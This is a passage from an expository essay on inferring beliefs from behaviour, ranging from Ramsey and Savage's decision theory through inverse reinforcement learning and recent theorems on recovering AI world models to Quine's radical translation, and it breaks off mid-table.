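1. Find something that the person does not care about for its own sake, such as whether a coin lands heads. Ramsey called this an *ethically neutral* proposition.
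2. Suppose she would rather have a holiday than a coat. If she does not mind whether she gets the holiday on heads and the coat on tails or the other way round, she believes in heads to degree 1/2.
3. Use the coin to measure how much she wants other things. If she is indifferent between a piano for certain and a toss for the holiday or the coat, the piano is halfway between them in value.
4. Use these values to measure her other beliefs. Count the holiday as 1 and the coat as 0. If she is indifferent between something worth 0.7 and "the holiday if it rains, the coat if not", she believes in rain to degree 0.7.

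The last step goes wrong if a holiday is worth less in the rain. Ramsey therefore took the outcomes to be complete courses of the world, including the weather. He acknowledged that an experimenter would need "the power of the Almighty" to offer them.

The American statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known theorem of this kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He defined an *act* as an assignment of a consequence to every possible state of the world, such as "1 dollar if it rains, nothing if not". His main conditions on a person's preferences were these:

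- She can compare any two acts, and if she prefers f to g and g to h, she prefers f to h.
- States in which two acts have the same consequence make no difference to her preference between them.
- If she prefers one consequence to another, she still prefers it when she would receive it only if a certain event happened. The exception is a *null* event, one for which she never minds what she would receive.
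- Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
- She is not indifferent between all consequences, and she can divide the possibilities into events so unlikely that changing an act's consequence on any one of them would not reverse a preference.

Anyone who meets these conditions, and a technical one for acts with infinitely many consequences, chooses as if she had a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence. She prefers the act with the higher expected utility, which is the average utility of its consequences weighted by the probabilities of the states. The utilities are unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. Savage claimed that the probabilities are unique without qualification.

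An experimenter can easily measure a willing subject's probability for an event. He lets Mary choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if a ticket drawn from 100 is one of the first 50, then raises or lowers the number of winning tickets depending on her choice. Seven such choices locate her probability of rain to within a hundredth. But someone listening to a colleague does not usually conduct such an experiment. The method also does not help a programmer decide which probabilities to give a robot, because the robot has no preferences among bets until he programs them in.

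### Two probabilities for one bettor

Suppose someone is indifferent between 1 dollar if it rains and 2 dollars if it stays dry, and let p be his probability of rain. If a dollar is worth the same to him in both cases, then p × 1 = (1 − p) × 2, so p is 2/3. But he might sell ice cream and earn nothing on rainy days, making a dollar worth twice as much to him in the rain. Then p × 2 = (1 − p) × 2, so p is 1/2, even though his choices are the same.

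More generally, if a dollar is worth k times as much in the rain, p is 2/(2 + k), which can be anything between 0 and 1. Further bets cannot determine p, because probability and value enter the calculation only as a product. For any set of states, we can multiply each state's probability by a positive number, divide all the utilities in that state by the same number, and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number can be different for each state. The expected utility of every act changes by the same factor, so the person's ranking of the acts is unchanged.

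Watching the bettor learn does not reveal which probability he started with either. Suppose he hears a forecast that is twice as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. By Bayes' rule, a probability of 2/3 rises to 4/5, and a probability of 1/2 rises to 2/3. In both cases he is now indifferent between getting 1 dollar if it rains and 4 dollars if it stays dry.

Savage's theorem gives 2/3 because it represents the bettor with utilities that are the same in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's conditions do not imply that the person's actual utilities are the same in every state, and concludes that it is "untestable" whether Savage's probabilities are the person's actual beliefs. This conclusion is correct if choices are the only test.

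Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane gave a clear example in "State-Dependent Utilities" (1990), where the probability inferred from a trader's choices depends on the currency. In a simplified version, a euro will be worth either 2 dollars or 1 dollar tomorrow. The trader is indifferent between a bet that pays 1 dollar if the euro is worth 2 dollars and a bet that pays 2 dollars if it is worth 1. If the experimenter assumes that a dollar has constant value, the trader's probability that the euro will be worth 2 dollars is 2/3. In euros, the same bets pay half a euro and 2 euros, so if the experimenter assumes instead that a euro has constant value, the probability is 4/5. The trader meets Savage's conditions either way, and the experimenter cannot tell from his choices which currency to hold constant.

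Predicting someone's bets does not require separating their beliefs from their needs. An insurer can sell health insurance to people who value money differently when they are ill without making this separation. It does matter to a neighbour who wants to know whether the ice-cream seller expects rain.

### A husband who bets on an operation

The game theorist Robert Aumann put the problem to Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987. His example was a man whose beloved wife faces a dangerous operation. The man's bets on the outcome reflect both his estimate of her chances of survival and how much money would mean to him without her.

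Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, developed the case by making the husband, Mr Smith, a surgeon whose professional opinion his wife would like to know. She asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets. If she lives, x dollars have a utility of x to him. What the theorist finds depends on how Mr Smith would react to her death:

| If she dies, Mr Smith | Utility of x dollars then | His actual probability of success | What Savage's method gives |
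| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| becomes cautious | √x | 1/2 | No consistent answer |
| renounces wealth | −x | 2/3 | Failure less likely than an impossible event |
| stops caring about anything | the same for every x | 1/2 | Success certain |
| enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | 1/2 | Success has probability 2/3 |

The cautious husband violates Savage's condition that the size of the prize should not affect which event he bets on. Suppose he can bet either that the operation will fail, or that it will succeed and someone will also draw the one winning ticket out of five. He gives the second event a probability of 1/10. For a prize of 100 dollars he still bets on it, because 1/10 × 100 is 10 while 1/2 × √100 is 5. For 9 dollars he bets on failure, because 1/10 × 9 is 0.9 while 1/2 × √9 is 1.5. The husband who renounces wealth violates Savage's preceding condition, since he prefers more money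 to less overall but less to more if his wife dies.

The other two husbands meet every condition, so the theorist has no warning that anything is wrong. One seems certain that his wife will live, although he thinks it no more likely than not. The other is in the same position as the ice-cream seller. Baccelli concluded that the theorem supports much less than its uniqueness claim suggests. If an event makes a difference to someone's choices, it follows that he gives it a probability above zero, but nothing else about his probabilities follows, including whether he thinks one event more likely than another.

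In his reply to Aumann, Savage admitted that the difficulties were real but kept the theory. He said he could contemplate an outcome in which Mr Smith's wife died in the medical sense and yet returned to him in good health. If the theory includes such outcomes, it can treat a consequence as the same whether the operation succeeds or fails. But nobody can offer Mr Smith this outcome, so his choices cannot reveal how he would rank it.

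### Questions about a coin that controls the weather

The ice-cream seller's choices don't show how much a dollar is worth to him in rain compared with sunshine. To find out, we could ask him to imagine that a fair coin decides between rain and sunshine. Would he rather have a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it is sunny? If he has no preference, a dollar is worth the same to him in both, and his real bets imply a 2/3 probability of rain. If he would need 2 dollars in sunshine to match 1 dollar in rain, his bets imply a probability of 1/2.

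Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved that imaginary acts of this kind, in which an experiment decides both the state and the prize, can determine a unique probability. Baccelli discusses a theorem by the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler that also relies on more than actual choices, and he argues that every complete solution must.

The drawback is that the seller can only answer in words. Economists wanted to infer beliefs from bets partly to find the beliefs a person is prepared to act on. The experimenter has to trust the seller's answer about an imaginary coin, just as he would if he simply asked how likely rain is. The question about the coin still has an advantage, because the seller can answer it without having a number in mind.

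Ramsey's method does not avoid the problem. His outcomes include the weather, so "rain and a dollar" and "sunshine and a dollar" are different outcomes and may have different values. But to compare them with an ethically neutral coin, the experimenter would have to make the weather depend on the coin toss, which is why he would need the power of the Almighty.

Some real choices provide further evidence. The Belgian economist Jacques Drèze, who published Aumann's letter, developed a theory for people who can influence the event they are betting on. If Mr Smith can pay for a better surgeon, for instance, we can infer something about how much he wants his wife to live from the amount he is willing to pay. We can't use this method for events that nobody can influence, such as tomorrow's rain.

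Another response is to choose one of the probability functions by convention. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accept that preferences of this kind fit many probability functions, and give a reason from economic theory to call one of them the person's subjective probabilities. That may be enough for an economist, but Mrs Smith wants to know what her husband thinks of the operation, and a convention helps her only if there is some reason to expect it to match his opinion.

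In ordinary cases, general knowledge may be enough. Most office workers value a dollar about equally on wet and dry days, so 2/3 is a sensible estimate for an office worker who makes these bets. But the describer got this estimate partly from what he already knew about the person's needs.

### Changing the rule for choosing

So far the bettor has always maximised expected utility. The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed in "Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief" (2000) that one can also change this rule and adjust the beliefs to match. On his scale, 1 means certainly false and 10 means certainly true, so a probability p becomes 9p + 1.

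On this scale, a bettor who gives rain a probability of 2/3 believes in rain to degree 7 and in dry weather to degree 4. These degrees add up to 11, so they are not probabilities even when divided by 10, the top of the scale. Suppose he scores each bet by multiplying the prize by one less than his degree of belief. A bet that pays 1 dollar if it rains then scores 6 × 1, and a bet that pays 2 dollars if it stays dry scores 3 × 2, so he is still indifferent between them. All his other choices stay the same too. His choices therefore do not show that his degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

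In Zynda's example, 7 out of 10 seems to be the same belief in different units, as 20 degrees Celsius is the same temperature as 68 degrees Fahrenheit. But this does not seem true of every case. *Realism and representations in decision theory* examines several kinds of representation that yield the same preferences and argues that not all of them are psychologically equivalent. The ice-cream seller's two probabilities, for example, are different beliefs. If a neighbour asks whether it will rain, an honest seller says "probably" in one case and "it could go either way" in the other.

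Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in "Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory" (2011) that theorems like Savage's cannot establish what degrees of belief are. Besides raising the problem of rival representations, they objected that real people's preferences often violate the theorems' conditions. If degrees of belief were defined in terms of preferences that meet these conditions, such people would have none, although they obviously find some things more likely than others.

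In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey had already stopped treating the numbers as measurements of a psychological quantity. He treated them instead as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility. This avoids having to decide between 2/3 and 7 out of 10, but we can then no longer use the numbers to answer Mrs Smith's question.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

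The simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can be wrong about what the person wants, even when the describer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a study of *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers what people want from what they do.

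One formal description of a person has two components. The *reward* assigns a value to each action in each state. The *planner* turns a reward into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward fit the person if together they produce the person's behaviour. Any reward can fit, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and does what the person does.

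Suppose Anna sets out for the 5:15 train every Friday and arrives just after it has gone. All of these pairs fit:

| What Anna wants | How she plans |
| --- | --- |
| To catch the train | Sensibly, but she underestimates the walk |
| Nothing | She behaves this way whatever the reward |
| To do exactly what she does, step by step | She always takes the most rewarding next action |
| To avoid everything she does, step by step | She always takes the least rewarding next action |
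| To miss the train | As in the first row, but with the goal reversed |

Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Their argument about the three middle rows goes like this:

1. Start with the simplest pair that fits Anna, whatever it is.
2. A short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns it into a description of her behaviour.
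3. Another short instruction turns that description into any of the middle rows. For the second row it is "do this, whatever the reward".
4. Each middle row is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair.

The last row differs from the first only by two minus signs, so the two are about equally long. A preference for simplicity therefore gives no significant reason to think that Anna wants to catch the train rather than miss it.

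The proofs assume a programming language in which these instructions are short. Someone could design a language in which the whole first row is a single symbol, but only if they already knew which row they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, without proving it, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the middle rows. Part of their evidence was an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a correct planner would have to include the exact size of every such effect. The comparison between the first and last rows does not depend on this conjecture about the middle rows.

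They concluded that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what counts as reasonable planning or which rewards are likely. The observer cannot learn these from behaviour alone. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about what another person wants and where that person has gone wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann thought one early attempt was promising. It started with a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit a person's systematic mistakes. Rohin Shah and colleagues published this work as "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (2019). They found that learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but this gain was smaller than the loss from using a type of planner that a program could learn. The method is not a counterexample to the theorem, because starting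 near rationality is itself a normative assumption.

Beliefs are part of the planner in this scheme, so the result does not apply directly to them. Reversing Anna's goal does not change her false belief about the length of the walk, and the middle rows do not use that belief. Getting an opposite belief requires reversing something else. Suppose the rain bettor gives rain a probability of 1/3, but always confuses the two sides of a bet and weighs each prize by the probability of the other outcome. He then chooses exactly like someone who gives rain a probability of 2/3 and makes no mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann did not prove a theorem about such cases, but their argument about the reversed goal seems to apply, since confusing the two sides is also easy to describe and a second reversal restores the original.

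McCarthy's seven criteria for a belief predicate do better here than simplicity alone. They include economy, which is a preference for simplicity, but another criterion requires that a machine do what it believes will achieve its goals. This counts against describing a bettor as always confusing the two sides. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, that criterion is a normative assumption. McCarthy included it in his definition of a good ascription, so he did not need to derive it from behaviour. It does not help determine what the ice-cream seller believes, because he acts rationally on either probability.

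### Ranges and comparisons

A describer may be able to avoid exact numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that some systems allow imprecise probabilities, such as intervals or sets of values. Someone who hears a speaker say that it will probably rain can then record only that the speaker's probability of rain is above 1/2. This meets the expressive requirement clearly better than an exact number would, because the record contains no more than the listener knows.

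Ranges of probability also describe some people whose choices don't fit any exact probabilities. In a problem Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they give black a probability below 1/3. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they give black more than 1/3. Someone who gives black the whole range from 0 to 2/3, and judges each bet by its worst case, would make both choices. So would someone who gives black exactly 1/3 but dislikes bets with unknown odds.

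Measuring a range of probabilities by choices takes more information than measuring a single probability, because a range has two ends. Suppose a ticket pays $3 if it rains. A man will buy it for anything below $1.50, sell it for anything above $2, and do neither in between. If a dollar is worth the same to him whether or not it rains, his probability of rain runs from 1/2 to 2/3. If a dollar is worth twice as much to him when it rains, his probability runs from 1/3 to 1/2. Each range allows for the man's hesitation, but not for the describer's ignorance of how much more or less a dollar is worth to him in the rain. To cover that as well, the describer would have to widen the range, and without some limit on that difference in worth, it would run almost from 0 to 1.

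Comparative judgements inferred from bets have the same weakness. If a dollar is worth four times as much to the ice-cream seller in the rain, his original indifference implies that he gives rain a probability of 1/3. If he is offered the same prize for either outcome, he still bets on rain, although he thinks dry weather is twice as likely.

But a describer can often learn a comparison in another way. He may have heard Mary say that rain is more likely than not, or know that she has just read a gloomy forecast. FIPA's operator for leaning towards an answer expresses this kind of judgement. A few such comparisons require much less information than a probability does, as long as the formalism does not require a comparison between every pair of events. A complete ranking that included the hundred tickets would again give Mary's probability of rain to within a hundredth, so the describer would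 need as much information as before.

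## An agent observed only through its actions

To measure Mary's belief about rain, an experimenter has to offer her bets. Most observers can't do that, and see only what an agent does as it goes about its work. *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1994) aims to define mental states precisely enough for such observers to ascribe them, and treats ascription as a search. Given the agent's actions and whatever else he knows about it, the observer looks for beliefs, preferences and a decision rule that would make those actions the agent's best choices.

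### A robot looking for a can

Brafman and Tennenholtz (1995), in *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*, describe an agent's mental state in terms of these parts:

- The agent's *possible worlds* are those compatible with its local state, as in the local-state definition of knowledge.
- Its *beliefs* pick out the possible worlds that it treats as plausible. They may leave out the actual world, so the agent can be wrong.
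- Its *utility function* gives a number to every way that events could continue.
- Its *decision criterion* compares plans whose results depend on which plausible world is actual. *Maximin* chooses the plan with the best worst result, and the *principle of indifference* chooses the plan with the best average.

The *agency hypothesis* connects these parts to behaviour. Under this hypothesis, the agent always follows a plan that its criterion ranks highest when only the plausible worlds are considered. An observer who knows the utilities and the criterion can look for beliefs that make the hypothesis true of the actions he has seen.

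In one example, a robot is looking for a can at position A, B or C. It can recognise the can from 2 metres away, and if it walks x metres to reach the can, its utility is 30 − x. A is about 11 metres from the start, and B is about 4 metres from A. If the robot considers A and B plausible, the plan "go to A, then to B if necessary" gives it a utility of 19 if the can is at A and 15 if it is at B.

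The robot can do better by walking between them. Suppose A, B and C stand in a row, 4 metres apart, and the robot starts 10 metres from B, directly opposite. It walks about 10.2 metres to the midpoint between A and B, where it can see both, and then needs at most 2 metres more. Its utility is about 17.8 wherever the can is. Both its worst result and its average are better than under the first plan.

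The observer sees the robot set off up the left-hand side. Brafman and Tennenholtz reason that it would have gone straight to the can if it had considered only one position plausible, further to the right if it had considered B and C plausible, and up the middle if it had considered all three plausible. They therefore ascribe to the robot the belief that the can is at A or B. The observer can then predict that the robot will keep going until it can see where the can is, and will turn right if the can is at B.

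The step that excludes all three positions is doubtful. In the layout above, a maximin robot that goes up the middle sees B first and may have to check A before C, walking up to 16.6 metres. If it instead starts on the left, passes close to A and then moves along the row, it walks at most 15.6 metres. A robot that takes all three positions seriously therefore also sets off to one side, because it has to leave some position until last. Its best path starts only a few degrees from the other robot's. If the can is at neither A nor B, both robots go on to C, the only position left.

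This is a surprise for the robot that had ruled C out, and the observer has to revise the beliefs he ascribed to it. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest that when there is no surprise, the agent keeps exactly those plausible worlds that fit its new information. They prove that this rule adds almost no restriction for a large class of agents. If an observer can ascribe beliefs to such an agent at the start and after each surprise, he can also ascribe beliefs that follow the rule everywhere, whatever the machine is really doing.

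### Which agents fit the model

Some patterns of behaviour fit no set of beliefs. The 1994 paper characterised a class of *goal-seeking* agents whose behaviour does. Lang (2004), in *A Preference-based Interpretation of Other Agents' Actions*, describes goal-seeking agents as having all-or-nothing preferences, where an outcome either achieves the goal or does not. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision Criteria*, extended the result to maximin agents with any known utilities, as long as no two are equal.

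Their test looks for possibilities that the agent ignores. Suppose that going out without an umbrella is worth 3 in dry weather and 0 in rain, while taking one is worth 2 in dry weather and 1 in rain. A maximin agent that allowed for rain would take the umbrella. If the agent can't rule out rain and still leaves the umbrella at home, it must be treating dry weather as more plausible than rain. The observer can ascribe beliefs to the agent if and only if its choices meet two conditions:

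1. These comparisons never go round in a circle. The agent may not treat dry weather as more plausible than rain, rain as more plausible than snow, and snow as more plausible than dry weather.
2. Suppose that the agent prefers action a to action b in some situation. Among the most plausible worlds in that situation, take the one where b turns out worst. The agent must still prefer a when its only possibilities are that world and any other of the most plausible ones.

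Checking these conditions takes a great deal of evidence. The theorem assumes that the observer knows how the agent would rank all its actions for every set of worlds the agent might be unable to tell apart. There are seven such sets for the three positions of the can, and more than a million for 20 possible worlds. The observer must also know what the agent would do if its favourite action were unavailable. Observing the agent's path across a room provides only a very small part of this evidence.

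Several sets of beliefs may fit the evidence. *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1997) proposes two criteria for choosing between such models and gives conditions under which they lead to a unique choice. To choose, the algorithm in their 1995 paper looks for the *most general* beliefs, the ones that treat the most worlds as plausible and so make the fewest assumptions.

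For a maximin agent in a given local state, the most general beliefs are unique because an action that has the best worst result in each of two sets of worlds also has it in the two sets combined. The observer can therefore merge all the sets that explain the action into a single largest one. This merging can fail if the agent follows the principle of indifference. Suppose an action does better than its only alternative by 4 in world 2, but worse by 3 in each of worlds 1 and 3. It has the better average if the agent considers worlds 1 and 2 plausible, or worlds 2 and 3, but not if it considers all three plausible. The two explanations are equally large, so the observer can't choose between them by preferring the more general one.

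This preference affects the robot too. If the observer sees only that the robot went up the left-hand side, the most general explanation is that it considered all three positions plausible.

### What the observer has to assume

In the robot example, the observer knew what the robot wanted and how it made decisions. Both matter. The following table, based on an example by Brafman and Tennenholtz, gives the utility of four actions in two possible worlds:

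| Action | World 1 | World 2 | Rule that chooses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 60 | 10 | Minimise the largest regret |
| b | 40 | 20 | Minimise the largest ratio of the best available result to one's own |
| c | 30 | 21 | Maximin |
| d | 70 | 1 | Choose the best possible result |

*Regret* is the difference between the best available result in a world and the result the agent gets. Action a has a regret of 10 in world 1 and 11 in world 2, and every other action has a regret of at least 20 in one of the worlds.

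An observer can work out the agent's rule from its choice only if he has the numbers in this table. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that any agent that fits one of the first three rules also fits the other two, with different utilities. They also report that, when the utilities are unknown, an agent whose choices fit one of the four rules together with a ranking of worlds by plausibility also fits that rule with no ranking, taking every possible world into account. The ice-cream seller's choices allowed many combinations of belief and value, but here an observer can leave out every belief except what the agent knows.

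Lang shows how much a prediction depends on the kind of rationality the observer assumes, even when the agent's goal stays the same. In a simplified version of his example, a man wants to get from A to E, and the shortest way is through C. The observer sees him walk to F, from which he can reach E only by going back through A or by taking a long route through H. If the man prefers short routes and reconsiders as he goes, he will turn back. If he only avoids pointless detours and sticks to his first plan, he will go on to H. If he prefers short routes and never reconsiders, no plan explains what he has already done, so the observer cannot predict what he will do next.

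An observer can replace some of the missing evidence with an assumption about where beliefs come from. Milch and Koller (2000), in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, assume that all agents start with the same probabilities and that their beliefs differ only because they have observed different things. An observer who knows an agent's preferences can then infer from its actions what it has seen. For instance, if a government has secretly tested its enemy's vaccine, its purchases may show whether the vaccine works. The assumption is convenient for a computer model of a crisis, but the two sides in a real crisis rarely start from the same probabilities.

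Limits on memory and computing power make the task harder. Alechina and Logan (2010), in *Belief ascription under bounded resources*, studied agents that have such limits and ascribe beliefs and rules of inference to one another. They found that these ascriptions are not guaranteed to be correct, however long the agents observe each other.

### What competence requires an agent to have learned

So far, the observer has known how the world works and has tried to infer the agent's view of a particular fact, such as where the can is. Two more recent theorems concern the agent's view of how the world works. In both, the observer can watch the agent deal with a wide range of tasks and knows that the agent is good at them.

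Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, researchers at Google DeepMind, proved the first in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). A *causal model* specifies which variables influence which, and how strongly, so that it still gives the right answers when someone interferes with one of them. Richens and Everitt showed that an agent that keeps doing well under enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever affects its success. They assumed the following:

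- The agent's decision affects its utility directly, and does not change the other variables that the utility depends on.
- No single way of deciding is best under all the changes.
- For every change to an individual variable, and every random mixture of such changes, the agent's expected utility is within δ of the best possible.

The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions depend on numerical coincidences.

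The proof uses mixtures to measure what the agent has learned, much as the experimenter used lottery tickets to measure Mary's belief. Suppose an umbrella is worth 0.4 to an agent in any weather, while going without one is worth 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. The observer tells the agent that a machine will make it rain with probability q, and that otherwise the weather will be left alone. If p is the natural probability of rain, the agent should take the umbrella when (1 − q)(1 − p) is below 0.4.

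If the agent switches at q = 1/2, then 1 − p is 0.8, so p is 0.2. The observer then repeats the test after forcing the sky to be cloudy. If the agent now switches at q = 1/5, then 1 − p is 0.5, so p is 0.5. From these choices, the observer can infer that clouds make rain more likely, and by how much. If the agent may fall short by up to δ = 0.02, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.475 and q = 0.525, and the observer can only place p in the first test between about 0.16 and 0.24. For small δ, the error in the causal model grows in proportion to δ.

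In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Everitt varied the agent's goals instead of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Moore had also required this last condition for testing a sealed machine when only one copy was available. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then press the button", or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

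From the agent's behaviour alone, an observer can then extract the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given result. Suppose he wants to know how often pressing a sticky button opens a door:

1. He gives the agent a choice of two goals. It can step left, press the button 100 times and succeed if the door opens at most k times. Or it can step right, press the button 100 times and succeed if the door opens more than k times.
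2. He watches only the agent's first step, which shows which goal it has chosen.
3. He repeats this for different values of k. When k is very low the agent steps right, and when k is high it steps left.
4. If the agent switches when k is about 30, his estimate is 0.3.

If the true probability is P, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3 and a faultless agent, this is about 0.046 when n is 201 and 0.0046 when n is 20,001. With δ = 0.2 and n = 201, it is about 0.051, so long goals matter much more than perfect performance.

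The method fails for agents that pursue only one-step goals, and Richens and his colleagues proved that no other method would work. An agent choosing the best button for opening the door now has to know which button works most often, but not how often it works. Competence at a narrow task can also mislead an observer. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the paths of orbiting bodies. The networks predicted the paths well but did not apply Newton's laws when adapted to related physics problems.

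### Two treatments and an untried environment

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer who has seen an agent in only one environment can learn about how it will act after someone changes that environment. The observer sees all the agent's decisions and their results, but not its world model. The paper assumes that the agent chooses whatever is best according to its world model. It also assumes *grounding*, which means that the model is correct about the effects of every decision in the training environment.

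Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and tries to make as many patients as possible recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure. These are the results for every 100 patients on each treatment:

| Natural blood pressure | Patients | Recover on treatment 0 | Recover on treatment 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Poor | 60 | 20 | 20 |

The AI knows that Treatment 1 is better overall, by 60 recoveries to 40. Suppose all the patients also take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose?

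For the 40 patients who had good blood pressure anyway, the drug changes nothing. Nobody has seen the other 60 with good blood pressure, so a world model can include any assumption about how they would do with it and still fit all the results. Bellot and colleagues describe two such models. In the first, 20 patients will recover on treatment 0 and 80 on treatment 1. In the second, 80 will recover on treatment 0 and 40 on treatment 1. The AI's past behaviour is the same under both models, but treatment 1 is better under the first and treatment 0 is better under the second.

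The results do set some limits. On treatment 0, between 20 and 80 patients will recover, depending on what happens to the other 60. On treatment 1, between 40 and 100 will recover. The advantage of treatment 1, as the AI sees it, is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8 recoveries per patient. Bellot and colleagues prove that in a case like this the limits can't be tightened. Because the range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

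They call an agent *weakly predictable* if an observer can rule out at least one decision and *strongly predictable* if he can rule out all but one. When the agent has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out treatment 0 exactly when

P₁(good pressure, recovers) + P₀(good pressure, does not recover) > 1,

where the subscripts refer to the treatments. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2. It could never have exceeded 0.8, whatever the patients' results, because only 40% of them had good blood pressure to begin with. The observer can predict the AI's choice in the changed environment only if the changed condition was already common. If 80% of patients had good blood pressure, for instance, and 70% of all patients had it and recovered on treatment 1, while 40% had it and did not recover on treatment 0, the sum would be 1.1. He could then be sure that the AI would choose treatment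 1.

These limits are consistent with the theorems on world models, because those theorems assume an observer who sees much more. In the medical case, the observer could distinguish the two models with one more observation, by giving everyone the second drug and seeing which treatment the AI chooses. He could also adapt the 2024 method by telling the AI that a proportion q of patients take the drug, without saying which ones. An AI with the first model would recommend treatment 1 for every q. An AI with the second would switch to treatment 0 at q = 1/3, where treatment 1's advantage of 0.2 among two thirds of the patients balances its disadvantage of 0.4 among the rest. The observer can calculate the 0.4 from the switching point.

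This is of little help to someone who has to decide whether to use the AI before anyone has tried the combination of drugs. To recover the model with the 2024 method, he needs to see the AI's decisions in a very large number of changed environments, probably including the one he is worried about. He could describe these environments to the AI instead of creating them, but he would have to trust that it would act as it says, just as the economist had to trust the ice-cream seller's answers about an imaginary coin.

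Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer cannot infer from an AI's behaviour, however many environments he tries, whether it regards its decisions as harmful or fair. Whether a treatment harms a patient depends on how the same patient would have done on the alternative. Among the 60 patients with poor blood pressure, 20 recover on each treatment. If these are the same 20 people, treatment 1 harms nobody, but if they are different people, a fifth of all patients would have recovered on treatment 0 and do not recover on treatment 1. An AI that only counts recoveries behaves identically in both cases. Even a complete causal model of the kind recovered in 2024 cannot distinguish them, because it gives only the numbers who recover under each condition.

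### Whether a recovered model is a belief

Bellot and colleagues define a belief as a probability statement derived from the agent's world model. They add that the model represents the agent's decisions mathematically and implies nothing about how the agent works inside. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) takes a similar approach. It counts a system as an "as-if" agent, relative to some theory of rationality, if the system's effects on its environment are roughly the decisions that theory prescribes. On definitions like these, an agent whose behaviour yields a world model automatically has beliefs.

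People who think of beliefs as something inside the agent will want more than the 2025 theorem provides, because it shows only that the agent's behaviour determines a model, not that the agent uses one. Imagine a machine that contains only an enormous table with the right next step for every goal and every history up to some length. It meets the theorem's conditions for goals of that length, so an observer can extract the probability that the button opens the door, even though no entry in the table contains that number and the machine never calculates it.

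There is a reasonable argument that real agents use a model of their environment. The number of goals grows so fast with their length that no machine could store a table of steps for all of them. A competent agent therefore has to compute its steps from something much shorter, and a model of the environment is an obvious candidate. I find this argument persuasive for agents that are competent at long and varied goals, but it rests on memory limits and is not part of the proof.

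The recovered models also leave out much of what people mean by "belief". The user of the time-sharing system wanted to know whether the system believed his job had just run. That is a belief about a particular fact, and it changes from minute to minute. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can always see the state it is in, so there is no such belief to find. It recovers only general beliefs about what leads to what. Brafman and Tennenholtz's search finds beliefs about particular facts, but the observer has to supply the general ones.

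The other gap concerns the agent's mistakes. In both theorems, a competent agent must have a model that is close to the truth, and in the medical example grounding makes the model exactly true of the training environment. An observer who relies on these results can attribute a serious error to the agent only in matters where it has not had to perform well. If the agent often fails, the results are of little or no use, and the observer has to go back to looking for beliefs that make its actions sensible. That search allows for false beliefs, but the observer must first know what the agent wants.

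## A speaker of an unknown language

An observer who shares a language with an agent can often ask what it wants, but a linguist visiting a people whose language no outsider speaks cannot. She sees what they do and hears what they say, but she doesn't know what their words mean or what they believe. If she knew either, she could work out much of the other. For example, if a woman looks out of the door and speaks, someone who knows that she believes it is raining could guess what her words mean, and someone who knows what the words mean could learn what she believes.

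### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

W. V. Quine described this linguist's work in *Word and Object* (1960). A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist first guesses that it means "rabbit", then asks "Gavagai?" in other situations and notes when people agree. Suppose they agree exactly when a rabbit is in view. Quine pointed out that an undetached part of a rabbit and a rabbit *stage*, a brief segment of a rabbit's life, are also in view then, so the word might apply to any of these. In a passage reprinted in Sacramento State's *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, he wrote that a linguist who settles on whole rabbits assumes the speaker is enough like her to have a short word for rabbits and none for their stages or parts.

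She could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But she also has to translate "same", and she can do so in a way that protects either guess:

| What she asks about | Answer | If "gavagai" means rabbit | If "gavagai" means rabbit part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
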